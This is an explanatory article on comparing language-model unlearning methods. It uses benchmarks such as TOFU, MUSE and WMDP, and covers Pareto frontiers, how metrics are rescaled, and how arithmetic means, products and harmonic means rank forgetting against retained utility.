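# Comparing language model unlearning methods by single scores, utility floors and Pareto frontiers

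## Forgetting, retained utility and operating points

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen part of what it learned and keeps the rest. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives privacy, copyright and safety as the usual reasons for unlearning in large language models. Someone may use a data protection law to ask a company to delete their records when the company's model can still reproduce them. Authors have sued over the use of their books as training text. A developer may not want to release a model that can explain how to rebuild a virus.

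The clean solution is to train the model again without the data. That takes too much compute to repeat for every request, so most research studies less demanding edits to the finished model. The forget set is the data whose influence an edit should remove, and the retain set is the data on which the model should keep its performance. A retrained model is a reference model trained without the forget set, and it shows what successful forgetting would look like. Making one is practical in benchmarks because the researchers add the knowledge themselves. They fine-tune one copy of a general model (train it briefly on extra data) on both sets and another copy on the retain set alone.

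Every unlearning result has two measurements, and higher is better for both. The forgetting score, F, measures how much of the targeted knowledge is gone. Retained utility, U, measures performance on everything the model should keep. Neither score means much alone, because a model that answers every prompt with gibberish gets an excellent F, and the original model keeps all of its U without having forgotten anything.

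### What three benchmarks measure

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, by having GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. Since the authors do not exist, a model can only know about them from the fine-tuning. The forget set is 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. To measure forgetting, the benchmark computes how strongly a model prefers wrong answers to right ones on the forget set, does the same for a retrained model, and runs a statistical test on the two sets of values. The score is the test's p-value, and a high value counts as good forgetting because the test found no clear difference between the two models. Utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, which come from applying three measures of answer quality to the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and general facts about the world. One very low score pulls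 this mean down sharply.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text, half of it built from BBC news articles and the other half from the Harry Potter novels. In the Harry Potter half, the retain set comes from a fan wiki about the series, which makes the test deliberately hard because the model has to forget the books but keep the lore. *MUSE* measures forgetting in three ways: whether the model can continue a passage word for word, whether it can answer questions about the content, and whether an outsider can detect that the text was in the training data. It measures utility with the same kind of question answering on the retain set. *MUSE* also includes models retrained without the forget set. On questions about the news articles in the forget set, the original model scored 63.9 and the retrained one 33.1. A model that has never seen the articles still produces answers that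 overlap with the correct ones, so a score of zero is well below what real forgetting would produce.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, pair it with MMLU, a general knowledge test across 57 subjects, to measure retained utility. WMDP has 3,668 questions in the conference version of the paper and 4,157 in a preprint, so it is worth checking which set a result used. There is no retrained model to compare against, so the target for an unlearned model on WMDP is chance accuracy, which is 25% with four options. Fan and colleagues object that multiple-choice tests miss some of the damage unlearning does, because a model can still choose correct answers on MMLU after its free-form writing has deteriorated.

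### Five methods, and why forgetting costs utility

These methods recur in comparisons on the three benchmarks:

- Gradient ascent (GA) runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, raising the model's prediction loss there.
- GradDiff, or gradient difference, does the same while continuing ordinary training on the retain set.
- NPO, negative preference optimisation, lowers the probability of forget-set answers relative to the original model, with a push that fades as that probability falls.
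- SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer instead.
- RMU, representation misdirection for unlearning, drives the model's internal activations on forget-set text towards a fixed random vector and holds those on retain-set text near their original values.

GradDiff and RMU both minimise a sum, which Fan and colleagues write in general form as

forget loss + λ × retain loss,

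where λ is a weight that the experimenter picks. If a network stored the two kinds of knowledge in separate places, the weight would hardly matter, since training could satisfy both terms at once. The evidence is that it mostly does not store them that way. When Maini and colleagues applied GradDiff to Llama-2-7B with the 5% forget set, answer quality fell sharply on the other fictitious authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on facts about the world. The damage followed closeness to the forget set.

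RMU has the same problem on WMDP, though it doesn't show in the average MMLU score. Li and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B lost only one percentage point on MMLU, from 58.1% to 57.1%. But its accuracy dropped steeply on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, the subjects closest to the hazardous material. Anyone who needs the model to teach introductory virology would want a different U.

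Unlearning methods differ in how much utility they lose for a given amount of forgetting, so one method can be better than another. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, taught a small model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 fictitious people, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 of them. RMU reduced accuracy on those occupations to near chance, but it also reduced accuracy on the same people's majors from 99% to 19%. Accuracy on majors stayed at 97% with their own method, PINT, which makes the model's internal state statistically independent of the words to forget.

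### One method, many operating points

An unlearning method such as GradDiff or NPO can produce many different models. An operating point is the pair (F, U) that one method produces at one hyperparameter setting or checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training). A higher learning rate, a larger weight on forgetting or more training steps usually moves the point towards more forgetting and less utility.

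The weight λ is easy to misread because Fan and colleagues apply it to the retain loss, while Shkabrii and colleagues apply it to the forget loss. Raising λ therefore protects utility in the first formula and weakens that protection in the second.

Maini and colleagues plotted each method's forgetting and utility after every epoch (one pass over the forget set). Utility generally fell as forgetting increased, which is the reason they give for evaluating on both axes. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) contains similar curves and describes the ideal one as a path from the original model to the retrained one. In those plots, GradDiff strays far from that path and loses much of the model's utility.

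The rule has exceptions. In the TOFU plots, GradDiff sometimes zigzags, with utility dropping sharply as forgetting improves, then recovering over later epochs as forgetting worsens. With the 1% forget set, the paths are almost vertical, so utility barely changes, but forgetting remains poor (on Llama-2-7B the p-value never exceeded 0.01). NPO's unlearning slows on its own. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, tracked how strongly NPO pushes the model to forget and found that this fell to nearly zero shortly after the first epoch, after which further training changed little.

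Gradient ascent can go wrong in the other direction, by destroying utility. Lee and colleagues stopped each gradient ascent or NPO run at the first epoch where its utility fell below the retrained model's, which was 55.0 on the news articles. Gradient ascent ended at 0.0 there. If the rule worked as they describe it, utility fell from at least 55.0 to 0.0 within one epoch, and they recorded none of the usable points in between. Saving checkpoints more often or lowering the learning rate would probably have caught some of them.

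A table with one row per method therefore compares settings as much as methods. Even training length varies between papers. Maini and colleagues ran their main TOFU baselines for five epochs, while the TOFU experiments in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) ran for ten. Shkabrii and colleagues object that a single checkpoint shows only one point on a method's tradeoff. They instead ran about 2,400 settings across methods and benchmarks, which took roughly 2,000 GPU-hours.

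### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

Two operating points can be ranked without further argument when one dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. On WMDP, Li and colleagues compared RMU with three older methods on Zephyr-7B. RMU reduced accuracy on the biology questions to 31.2% and kept 57.1% on MMLU, while the best of the other three methods reached 43.8% and 51.2%. RMU's point dominates those of all three methods on both the biology and the cybersecurity questions.

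One method can dominate another even if they tie on one measure, provided it does better on the other. Wang and colleagues measure both forgetting and retention with extraction strength, which is high when a model can reproduce the rest of an answer exactly from only a short opening. In their results for the 1% TOFU forget set on Llama-2-7B, plain gradient ascent scored 0.0000 on the forget set and 0.0003 on the retain set. A variant that penalizes drift from the original model's retain-set predictions also scored 0.0000 on the forget set but 0.1676 on the retain set, so it dominates plain gradient ascent. NPO scored 0.1201 on the forget set and 0.4981 on the retain set. It forgot less than either of the other methods but retained far more, so it neither dominates them nor is dominated by them.

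The Pareto frontier is the set of operating points that no other available point dominates, so it contains only points that somebody has run. The MUSE news results provide a real example. The table uses the question-answering scores of Lee and colleagues, so a lower score on the forget set means more forgetting. "Retain training" is the extra term that turns gradient ascent into GradDiff, and "drift penalty" is the kind of penalty just described. The table also includes Task Vector, which subtracts from the model's weights the change that extra training on the forget set would cause, and Who's Harry Potter, which makes a similar subtraction on the output probabilities.

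| Method | Forget-set score (lower is better) | Retain-set score (higher is better) | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | none |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 31.0 | 27.3 | Who's Harry Potter |
| Gradient ascent + drift penalty | 50.2 | 44.8 | NPO + drift penalty |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | none |
| NPO + retain training | 54.6 | 40.5 | both drift-penalty variants |
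| NPO + drift penalty | 49.0 | 45.4 | none |
| Task Vector | 66.2 | 55.8 | none |
| Who's Harry Potter | 21.2 | 28.3 | none |

Dominance removes three of the eight rows. Gradient ascent and NPO stay on the frontier because they produce models that can no longer answer anything, so no other model forgets more. Task Vector stays because it has the highest utility, although it scores higher on the forget set than the original model did (66.2 against 63.9), so by this measure it has forgotten nothing. Being on the frontier therefore means only that no other available model is plainly better, which can be true of a useless model.

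### Two invented methods

An invented example is easier to reason about than real results, which come with different scales and awkward targets. Suppose someone runs two methods, A and B, at three settings each, from gentle to harsh. F and U each range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Operating point | Forgetting score F | Retained utility U | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (gentle) | 0.60 | 0.95 | B1 |
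| A2 (middle) | 0.85 | 0.85 | none |
| A3 (harsh) | 0.95 | 0.50 | B3 |
| B1 (gentle) | 0.75 | 0.96 | none |
| B2 (middle) | 0.80 | 0.80 | A2 |
| B3 (harsh) | 0.97 | 0.60 | none |

Within both method A and method B, each step to a harsher setting raises F and lowers U, so no point dominates another from the same method. Each method's own frontier therefore contains all three of its points.

When all six points are compared, three are beaten on both forgetting and retained utility. B1 beats A1 (0.75 against 0.60 for forgetting, and 0.96 against 0.95 for utility), A2 beats B2 by 0.05 on each measure, and B3 beats A3. The joint frontier, in order of increasing forgetting, is B1 at (0.75, 0.96), A2 at (0.85, 0.85) and B3 at (0.97, 0.60).

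Counting points favors B two to one, but the count depends on how many settings each method got, and a few more runs of A around its middle setting could change it. The best choice also depends on what the model is for. Someone who needs a utility of at least 0.90 will take B1. If the requirement is instead a forgetting score of at least 0.80, with as much utility as possible, A2 is the best choice, but raising that requirement to 0.95 makes B the better method again. The winner under a composite score, which combines F and U into one number, would depend on the formula.

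So which method is better, A or B? There is no answer until someone chooses a rule for comparing them.

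## Putting both measurements on comparable scales

In the invented example, F and U both ran from 0 to 1, and higher was better, but real measurements rarely come in this form. Before plotting or combining them, researchers have to decide which direction counts as forgetting, what level counts as complete forgetting, what utility to compare with, and how to handle values outside the range. These decisions can change which method comes out best, but papers tend to put them in an appendix.

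Some of these decisions matter only when a single score combines F and U. For example, dividing every utility score by the same constant keeps the models in the same order, so the same models stay on the Pareto frontier. But measuring forgetting as distance from a target can reorder the models, and capping scores can create ties, so either can change the frontier.

### Orientation

Most tests of forgetting measure leakage, which is how much of the targeted knowledge the model still shows, so lower is better. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a shared code base for unlearning experiments, turns leakage into a forgetting score by subtracting it from 1. For example, an extraction strength of 0.12 becomes a forgetting score of 0.88.

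A metric's direction is worth checking before inverting it, because papers can define the same metric in opposite directions. TOFU's truth ratio compares the probability of a reworded correct answer with the probability of wrong answers. Maini and colleagues divide wrong by right, so their ratio rises as a model forgets, while Dorna and colleagues divide right by the sum of right and wrong, so theirs falls. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.2, the ratio is 0.33 by the original definition and 0.75 by the newer one. If the model then forgets and gives both answers 0.3, the ratios become 1.00 and 0.50. Applying the newer paper's inversion to the original ratio would therefore give a model a lower score for forgetting more.

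### The target for forgetting

Computing 1 minus the metric also makes zero leakage the target for a perfect score. A model that never saw the forget set can't reach that target. In the example above, the model with no preference between right and wrong answers gets a forgetting score of only 0.50, and it can score higher only by preferring wrong answers.

Exact memorization, the share of tokens (roughly, words) that a model predicts correctly from the preceding text, has the same problem. Shkabrii and colleagues illustrate it with a nine-token answer about an author's parents. After unlearning, the model no longer predicts "florist", "game" or "developer", but it still gets the other six tokens right because words such as "was" and "a" are easy to guess. Its forgetting score would be only 0.33, even though it has lost the facts.

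Dorna and colleagues combine four leakage measures on TOFU, inverted so that less leakage gives a higher score. Their retrained model scores 0.31, while GradDiff scores 0.97. Treating lower leakage as always better rewards methods for over-forgetting and gives a low score to the retrained model, which defines successful unlearning.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, use the retrained model as the target instead. For each leakage measure they calculate

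|unlearned − retrained| / |original − retrained|,

limit the result to between 0 and 1, and subtract it from 1 to get a forgetting score. On the same benchmark, with the same model size and the same four kinds of measure, the retrained model now scores 1.00.

The MUSE news results from the previous section show how much this matters. The last column uses a one-sided target, so any model at or below the retrained level gets the maximum score.

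| Model | Forget-set score | F, target of zero | F, distance from retrained | F, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained | 33.1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 21.2 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 31.0 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| NPO + drift penalty | 49.0 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

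Gradient ascent drops from the best forgetting score to the worst, level with a model that has forgotten nothing. Whether this is fair depends on the purpose of unlearning. In a privacy case, strange behaviour around one person's name can reveal that the name was in the training data, so over-forgetting is itself a failure. For hazardous knowledge, the one-sided target is arguably fairer, because it doesn't matter if an outsider can tell that the model has lost its knowledge of virology.

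Distance has its own weakness because it doesn't show whether a model is above or below the retrained one. Who's Harry Potter is 11.9 points below the retrained model, and a model 11.9 points above the retrained model would get the same 0.61 while still leaking. A signed measure avoids this. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports one for privacy that is positive for over-forgetting and negative for under-forgetting.

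The retrained models that serve as the target also differ slightly from one another. Kwon and colleagues retrained image classifiers from different random seeds and compared them with each other on a scale where 1 means identical accuracy. On a 100-class task, the retrained models scored 0.985 against each other and one of the edited models scored 0.988, so differences that small are probably noise.

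When the target is chance accuracy, as on WMDP, it depends on the number of answer options. The occupation test by Shkabrii and colleagues has eight options, so chance is 12.5%. Accuracy below chance isn't a sign of better forgetting. In *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to remove knowledge of cyberattacks from Llama-3-8B. Accuracy fell from 62.0% to 13.9% on questions where guessing would get 25%. The model's fluency rating also fell, from 5.62 to 1.00, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers to anything.

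### The baseline for utility

Raw utility scores are hard to compare between studies because one original model may score 62% on MMLU and another 45%. Dorna et al. and Kwon et al. both divide the unlearned model's score by the original model's, so 1 means no loss.

On a multiple-choice test, plain division is too generous. A model that knows nothing still gets 25% on MMLU by guessing. Suppose unlearning lowers a model's MMLU score from 58% to 41.5%. The plain ratio is

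41.5 / 58 = 0.72,

but the share of the score above chance that survives is

(41.5 − 25) / (58 − 25) = 16.5 / 33 = 0.50.

If the model's forgetting score F is 0.60, the harmonic mean of F and the utility score U is 0.65 when U is the plain ratio and 0.55 when U is corrected for chance.

If two models started from the same original, the correction never changes their order on U alone. But it changes how much lost utility a given gain in forgetting offsets, which can reverse a ranking based on both measurements. Here, model X is the one just described, and model Y is a gentler edit of the same original.

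| | F | MMLU | U, plain ratio | Harmonic mean | U, above chance | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.60 | 41.5% | 0.72 | **0.65** | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Model Y | 0.50 | 49.0% | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.73 | **0.59** |

Published results show gaps this large between raw and chance-corrected scores. Koh and colleagues propose a method that applies unlearning most strongly to the words the model is least sure of. On WMDP, it lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 45.0% to 35.2%, which keeps 78% of the raw score but only 51% of the score above chance. In experiments by Lang and colleagues, NPO lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU score from 62.2% to 23.0%, slightly worse than guessing. Dividing the second score by the first would still give a utility of 0.37. The corrected value is just below zero, so it makes sense to count negative values as 0.

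Tests of free-form answers have no exact chance level, but a model that doesn't know the answers can still score above zero, because a wrong answer can share phrasing with the right one. Maini and colleagues measured the word overlap between Llama-2-7B's answers and the correct ones. The model scored 0.36 before it had seen any text about the fictitious authors and 0.98 after fine-tuning. An unlearned model that scored 0.50 on the retain set would keep about half of the fine-tuned score but only about a fifth of what fine-tuning had added.

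### Utility above the original model

Dividing by the original model's score gives a number between 0 and 1 only if unlearning never improves utility. Dorna and colleagues say it never does on TOFU, but in the later search by Shkabrii and colleagues, NPO and UNDIAL both had higher utility than the original model. UNDIAL trains the model towards its own earlier predictions, adjusted to make the forget-set words less likely. Both methods fine-tune on retain-set answers, some of which are also in TOFU's utility test, so the gain probably comes from extra training on test material.

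Shkabrii and colleagues count any score above the original model's as 100% when they summarise results. This seems right for comparing unlearning methods, since otherwise a method could make up for weak forgetting with unrelated training. The cap hides any difference between methods at 100%, so the uncapped values belong in the results too.

Koh and colleagues leave utility uncapped and multiply the percentage of utility lost by a measure of how badly forgetting failed. Lower is better for both. One baseline, SCE, applies the forgetting loss only to named entities. With the 10% forget set on Llama-2-7B, it scored 5.67 for forgetting, where anything above 1.3 is a failure, but its utility rose by 2.1%. The product was −12.1, the best in the comparison, which Koh and colleagues attribute to the utility gain. When the utility loss is negative, worse forgetting improves the score. A cap alone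 wouldn't fix the formula, because a utility loss of zero makes the product zero however poor the forgetting is.

### TOFU's forget quality is a p-value

The 1.3 in that example comes from TOFU's forget quality, the p-value mentioned earlier, which needs separate handling because it isn't a proportion. The p-value comes from a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models. At each value, the test compares the share of each model's ratios at or below it, and the test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Both over-forgetting and leftover knowledge lower the p-value, so the retrained model is already the target.

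A p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 means the test detects a difference between the models. In Maini and colleagues' examples, comparing two models trained on the same data gave a p-value of 0.90, while comparing a retrained model with one that still retained information from the forget set gave about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

Averaging p-values like these with a utility score makes little sense. In the TOFU results of Kwon and colleagues, UNDIAL has a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹² and NPO about 0.01. These differ by nine orders of magnitude, yet replacing one with the other changes an arithmetic mean with utility by only 0.005. Replacing RMU's 0.58 with SimNPO's 0.81 changes the mean by 0.12, although neither method differs clearly from the retrained model on the test. With a harmonic mean, utility has almost no effect when p is tiny, because the mean is then roughly 2p.

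Papers therefore report the logarithm of the p-value. Kwon and colleagues use log₁₀, which runs from −21.4 for the original model to 0 for the retrained one. Koh and colleagues flip the sign so that lower is better, and a p-value of 0.05 becomes 1.3.

The logarithm spreads the values out, but the scale still depends on the number of questions. For the original Llama-3.2-1B model, which had forgotten nothing, Koh and colleagues report 20.8 with the 10% forget set (400 questions) and 2.9 with the 1% set (40 questions). The smaller test provides less evidence of a difference, so it is also easier to pass. When Koh and colleagues average this number over three sizes of forget set, the largest set tends to dominate. It is safer to treat forget quality as a pass-or-fail test, or to report it in its own column and leave it out of the overall score, as Kwon and colleagues do.

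### When each axis is already an average

TOFU's model utility is already a harmonic mean of nine scores before anyone compares it with forgetting. The three measures behind those scores are the probability of the correct answer, the word overlap with it, and the truth ratio, inverted so that higher is better. If eight scores are 0.8 and one is 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.72 and the harmonic mean is

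9 / (8/0.8 + 1/0.1) = 0.45.

The low score now noticeably lowers the total, but a very different model with nine scores of 0.45 would get the same total.

Dorna and colleagues later combined TOFU's utility with a fluency score from a classifier that checks answers to forget-set questions for gibberish. Kwon and colleagues do the same. They report a combined utility of 0.75 for RMU and 0.88 for the simpler version of their own method, a one-step edit to the weights. RMU kept more of TOFU's utility (0.85 against 0.79) but ranks lower on the combined score because its fluency on the forget set was only 0.66. For someone who cares mainly about retained knowledge, the combined score puts these two methods in the wrong order.

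Lang and colleagues looked for the same kind of loss on the forgetting side. They used GPT-4o to write roughly 34,000 questions on cyberattacks, had seven doctoral students check them, and labelled each with the skills it tests, in 13 areas such as "reconnaissance" and "collection". They then ran eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, saving four checkpoints per run. They treated each checkpoint as a student and used cognitive diagnosis, a method from educational testing, to estimate its mastery of each skill from its pattern of right and wrong answers.

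On Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent with retain training cut accuracy from 62.0% to 16.8%. This looks like complete removal, but the diagnosis still found some mastery of "collection". NPO with retain training cut accuracy to 50.1% and left "reconnaissance" largely untouched. With a drift penalty instead of retain training, the two methods reached similar accuracy, 56.3% for gradient ascent and 57.4% for NPO. Gradient ascent had mainly removed "resource development", while NPO had weakened several areas. NPO also had the lower average mastery on the main diagnostic model (48.8 against 53.9), despite its slightly higher accuracy.

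Accuracy is still a good guide to the overall level of mastery, since its correlation with average mastery was 0.93 on that diagnostic model. But it doesn't show which skills remain, and a developer worried about one kind of attack needs to know that. The "collection" finding warrants some caution, because 16.8% is below chance and the evidence that skill survives is a model's estimate, not accuracy on the "collection" questions.

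The same run shows how much the choice of utility test can affect U. Gradient ascent with retain training fell from 62.2% to 59.8% on MMLU, but from 57.2% to 30.2% on ordinary computer science questions. By the plain ratio, its U is 0.96 on MMLU and 0.53 on the computer science questions.

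## Arithmetic means, products and harmonic means

A composite score turns each operating point into a single number, so it can rank two models even when neither dominates the other. Three formulas are common:

- arithmetic mean = (F + U) / 2
- product = F × U
- harmonic mean = 2FU / (F + U)

Some researchers use the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product and so ranks models in the same order as the product. For positive scores, the arithmetic mean, product and harmonic mean all rise whenever F or U rises. They differ in how much lost utility a given gain in forgetting can offset.

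### Exchange rates between forgetting and utility

The composite's exchange rate is the loss in U that offsets a small gain in F, leaving the composite unchanged, divided by that gain. It equals the composite's partial derivative with respect to F divided by its partial derivative with respect to U.

| Composite | Sensitivity to F | Sensitivity to U | Exchange rate | Rate at F = 0.3, U = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
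| Arithmetic mean | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | U | F | U/F | 3 |
| Harmonic mean | 2U²/(F + U)² | 2F²/(F + U)² | (U/F)² | 9 |

The last column describes a model that has kept most of its abilities but forgotten rather little. If new settings raise its F from 0.30 to 0.31, the arithmetic mean breaks even when U falls to 0.890, the product at 0.871 and the harmonic mean at 0.821. (The last loss is 0.079 and not 0.090 because the rate falls as F rises.)

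The rates invert when utility is the lower score. At F = 0.9 and U = 0.3, a 0.01 gain in forgetting still offsets a 0.01 loss of utility in the arithmetic mean, but it offsets a loss of only about 0.001 in the harmonic mean.

The arithmetic mean trades forgetting (F) against utility (U) at a fixed rate, however much the model has already forgotten. Experimenters can change that rate with weights. For example, with weights of 0.6 on F and 0.4 on U, a one-point gain in F makes up for a 1.5-point loss in U. With the product, a 1% relative gain in F makes up for a 1% relative loss in U. The harmonic mean increases most when the weaker score improves, so it favours balanced points.

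### The scores for methods A and B

Here are the three composites for the six invented operating points, with each method's best score in bold.

| Operating point | F | U | Arithmetic mean | Product | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.775 | 0.5700 | 0.735 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.85 | **0.850** | **0.7225** | **0.850** |
| A3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.4750 | 0.655 |
| B1 | 0.75 | 0.96 | **0.855** | **0.7200** | **0.842** |
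| B2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.6400 | 0.800 |
| B3 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.5820 | 0.741 |

Method B scores higher on the arithmetic mean, and method A scores higher on the product and the harmonic mean. In each case the deciding comparison is between B1 and A2. Moving from B1 to A2 raises forgetting by 0.10 and lowers utility by 0.11, a loss of 1.1 units of utility per unit of forgetting gained. For the arithmetic mean, the break-even ratio, at which a small trade leaves the score unchanged, is always 1, so B1 scores higher. At B1 the break-even ratio is 1.28 for the product and 1.64 for the harmonic mean. Both fall to 1 by A2, but they start high enough that A2 scores higher. All three margins are under 0.01, so in a real experiment they might not hold up with a second random seed.

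None of the composites chooses a dominated point, because any score that rises with both inputs is higher for the dominating point. A small exception occurs when one input is zero. The points (0, 0.5) and (0, 0.9) both have a product of 0, even though the second dominates the first.

But keeping only the point with the highest composite score discards the rest of the frontier. B3, the frontier point that suits someone who needs a forgetting score of at least 0.95, does not score highest under any of the three formulas. It would score highest under a weighted arithmetic mean at any exchange rate above about 2.1, but some frontiers have points that would not score highest under any choice of weights.

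### Rescaled scores and zeros

In the previous section, U was each model's utility divided by the original model's score. If the original model scored 0.60 on the utility test and a researcher skips that division, every U in the example shrinks to 60% of its value. The models don't change, and the same ones remain on the frontier.

| Composite | U as a share of the original's score | U as a raw score |
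|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | B wins, 0.855 to 0.850 | A wins, 0.680 to 0.665 |
| Product | A wins, 0.7225 to 0.7200 | A wins, 0.4335 to 0.4320 |
| Harmonic mean | A wins, 0.850 to 0.842 | B wins, 0.652 to 0.638 |

The arithmetic and harmonic means both reverse their rankings, but the product keeps its ranking because multiplying every U by 0.60 multiplies every product by 0.60 too. Utility now varies over a smaller range, so it has less influence on the arithmetic mean. It has also become the lower score at both A2 and B1, which makes the harmonic mean more sensitive to it. A harmonic mean is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper explains how it scaled each input.

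Subtracting a constant can also change the ranking by product. If U were accuracy on four-option questions, correcting for chance would turn A2's 0.85 into 0.80 and B1's 0.96 into 0.95. B1 would then have the higher product, 0.71 to A2's 0.68.

Programs usually compute a harmonic mean from reciprocals, and zero has no reciprocal, so the code must handle zero scores separately. Kwon and colleagues use a function from the OpenUnlearning code base that first replaces any score below 10⁻¹⁰ with 10⁻¹⁰. With two inputs, a zero then gives a composite of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, whatever the other score is. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, adds a small constant, ε, to the denominator, 2xy/(x + y + ε), so a zero input gives exactly zero. Both methods avoid an error and still put a model with a zero score at the bottom of the table.

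Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 produces exact zeros. Gradient ascent had a forgetting score of 0.00 on the MUSE news articles when the target was the retrained model, so its harmonic mean would be zero at any level of utility. If each axis is itself a harmonic mean of several tests, a zero on one test makes the whole composite zero.

### A product in use: the 2023 NeurIPS competition

The first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, ranked its entries by a product. It ran from September to November 2023 and attracted 1,121 teams. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules and analyses the top entries.

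The competition used image classifiers, not language models. The organisers trained a network to predict age groups from photographs of faces, then asked teams for an algorithm that would make it forget some of the people, whose photographs amounted to about 2% of the training data. The score was

F × (retain accuracy / retrained model's retain accuracy) × (test accuracy / retrained model's test accuracy).

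To measure F, the organisers ran each entry 512 times and also trained 512 models without the forget set. For each photograph in the forget set, they compared the unlearned and retrained models' confidence in the correct age group, and tried many simple threshold rules for telling the models apart. The error rates of the most successful rule determined a number, ε, which is small when the two kinds of model are hard to distinguish. The photograph's points halved each time ε rose by 0.5. A rule that is wrong 40% of the time about each kind of model gives an ε of about 0.4. If it is wrong only 10% of the time, ε is about 2.2 and the photograph earns a sixteenth as many points. F was the average over all the photographs. An entry could also lose points for over-forgetting, since that makes its models easy to tell from retrained ones.

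The organisers divided by the retrained model's accuracy because successful unlearning should leave accuracy at that level. An entry lost points for falling below it and, because the formula has no cap, could gain points by exceeding it. The division can't have changed the competition's ranking, because it used the same two constants for every entry, but it makes the score easier to interpret as a forgetting score reduced for lost utility.

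Having two accuracy terms matters more. If both ratios equal U, the score is F × U² and the exchange rate is U/(2F), half that of a plain product. With this formula, invented method B scores 0.691 and A scores 0.614, whereas A scored slightly higher with the plain product.

The organisers set a time limit instead of including speed in the product. They disqualified any entry that took more than eight hours to process 512 models, or about 56 seconds per model. They describe this limit as roughly 20% of the time that retraining takes.

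After the competition, Triantafillou and colleagues rescored seven of the top eight entries using estimates of F that required more computation. To save computing time, the competition had started all 512 runs of an entry from a single trained model. The ranking was stable across the more compute-intensive estimates, but the competition's version underestimated an entry called Fanchuan. That method adds no explicit noise, so its runs from one starting point may have been too similar to cover the range of retrained models. The results give some support for estimating F with less computation, but not for the choice of a product, since the tests varied only the estimate of F. Triantafillou and colleagues say the field lacks discussion of how to combine forgetting with utility, and they leave the question to future work.

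The top entries had very different tradeoffs, which the final scores alone don't show. Sebastian, which resets the smallest 99% of the weights and then trains on the retain set, had the highest F and also the largest utility penalty. SCRUB, an older method included for comparison, had high accuracy but a low F. Kookmin and Seif had high accuracy on the retain set and low accuracy on the test set, while an entry called Forget did worse on the retain set than on the test set.

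Several entries beat the existing methods on both F and the final score. The comparison somewhat favours the entries, because the teams had developed their algorithms with the final score as the target. To compensate, the organisers also used the final score to choose the existing methods' settings, trying up to 27 settings for each method.

### The case for the harmonic mean

Two papers from November 2026 still summarise their TOFU results with a harmonic mean, to keep a strong result on one axis from masking a weak result on another. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, write that a high score "requires all underlying components to be high". Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, call theirs "a conservative measure of balanced unlearning performance".

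The table below shows why people want this protection. It uses the forgetting (F) and utility (U) scores that Cong and colleagues report for Llama-2-7B with the 10% forget set. Their own method, EASE, leaves the model's weights unchanged and subtracts an estimate of the forget set's influence from the model's output scores. They also report the harmonic means, and the other two columns are calculated from F and U.

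| Method | F | U | Arithmetic mean | Product | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.450 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.480 | 0.146 | 0.30 |
| GradDiff | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.455 | 0.205 | 0.45 |
| EASE | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.640 | 0.403 | 0.63 |

Gradient ascent and GradDiff have almost the same arithmetic mean, even though gradient ascent destroyed the model. NPO has a higher arithmetic mean than GradDiff but a clearly lower harmonic mean.

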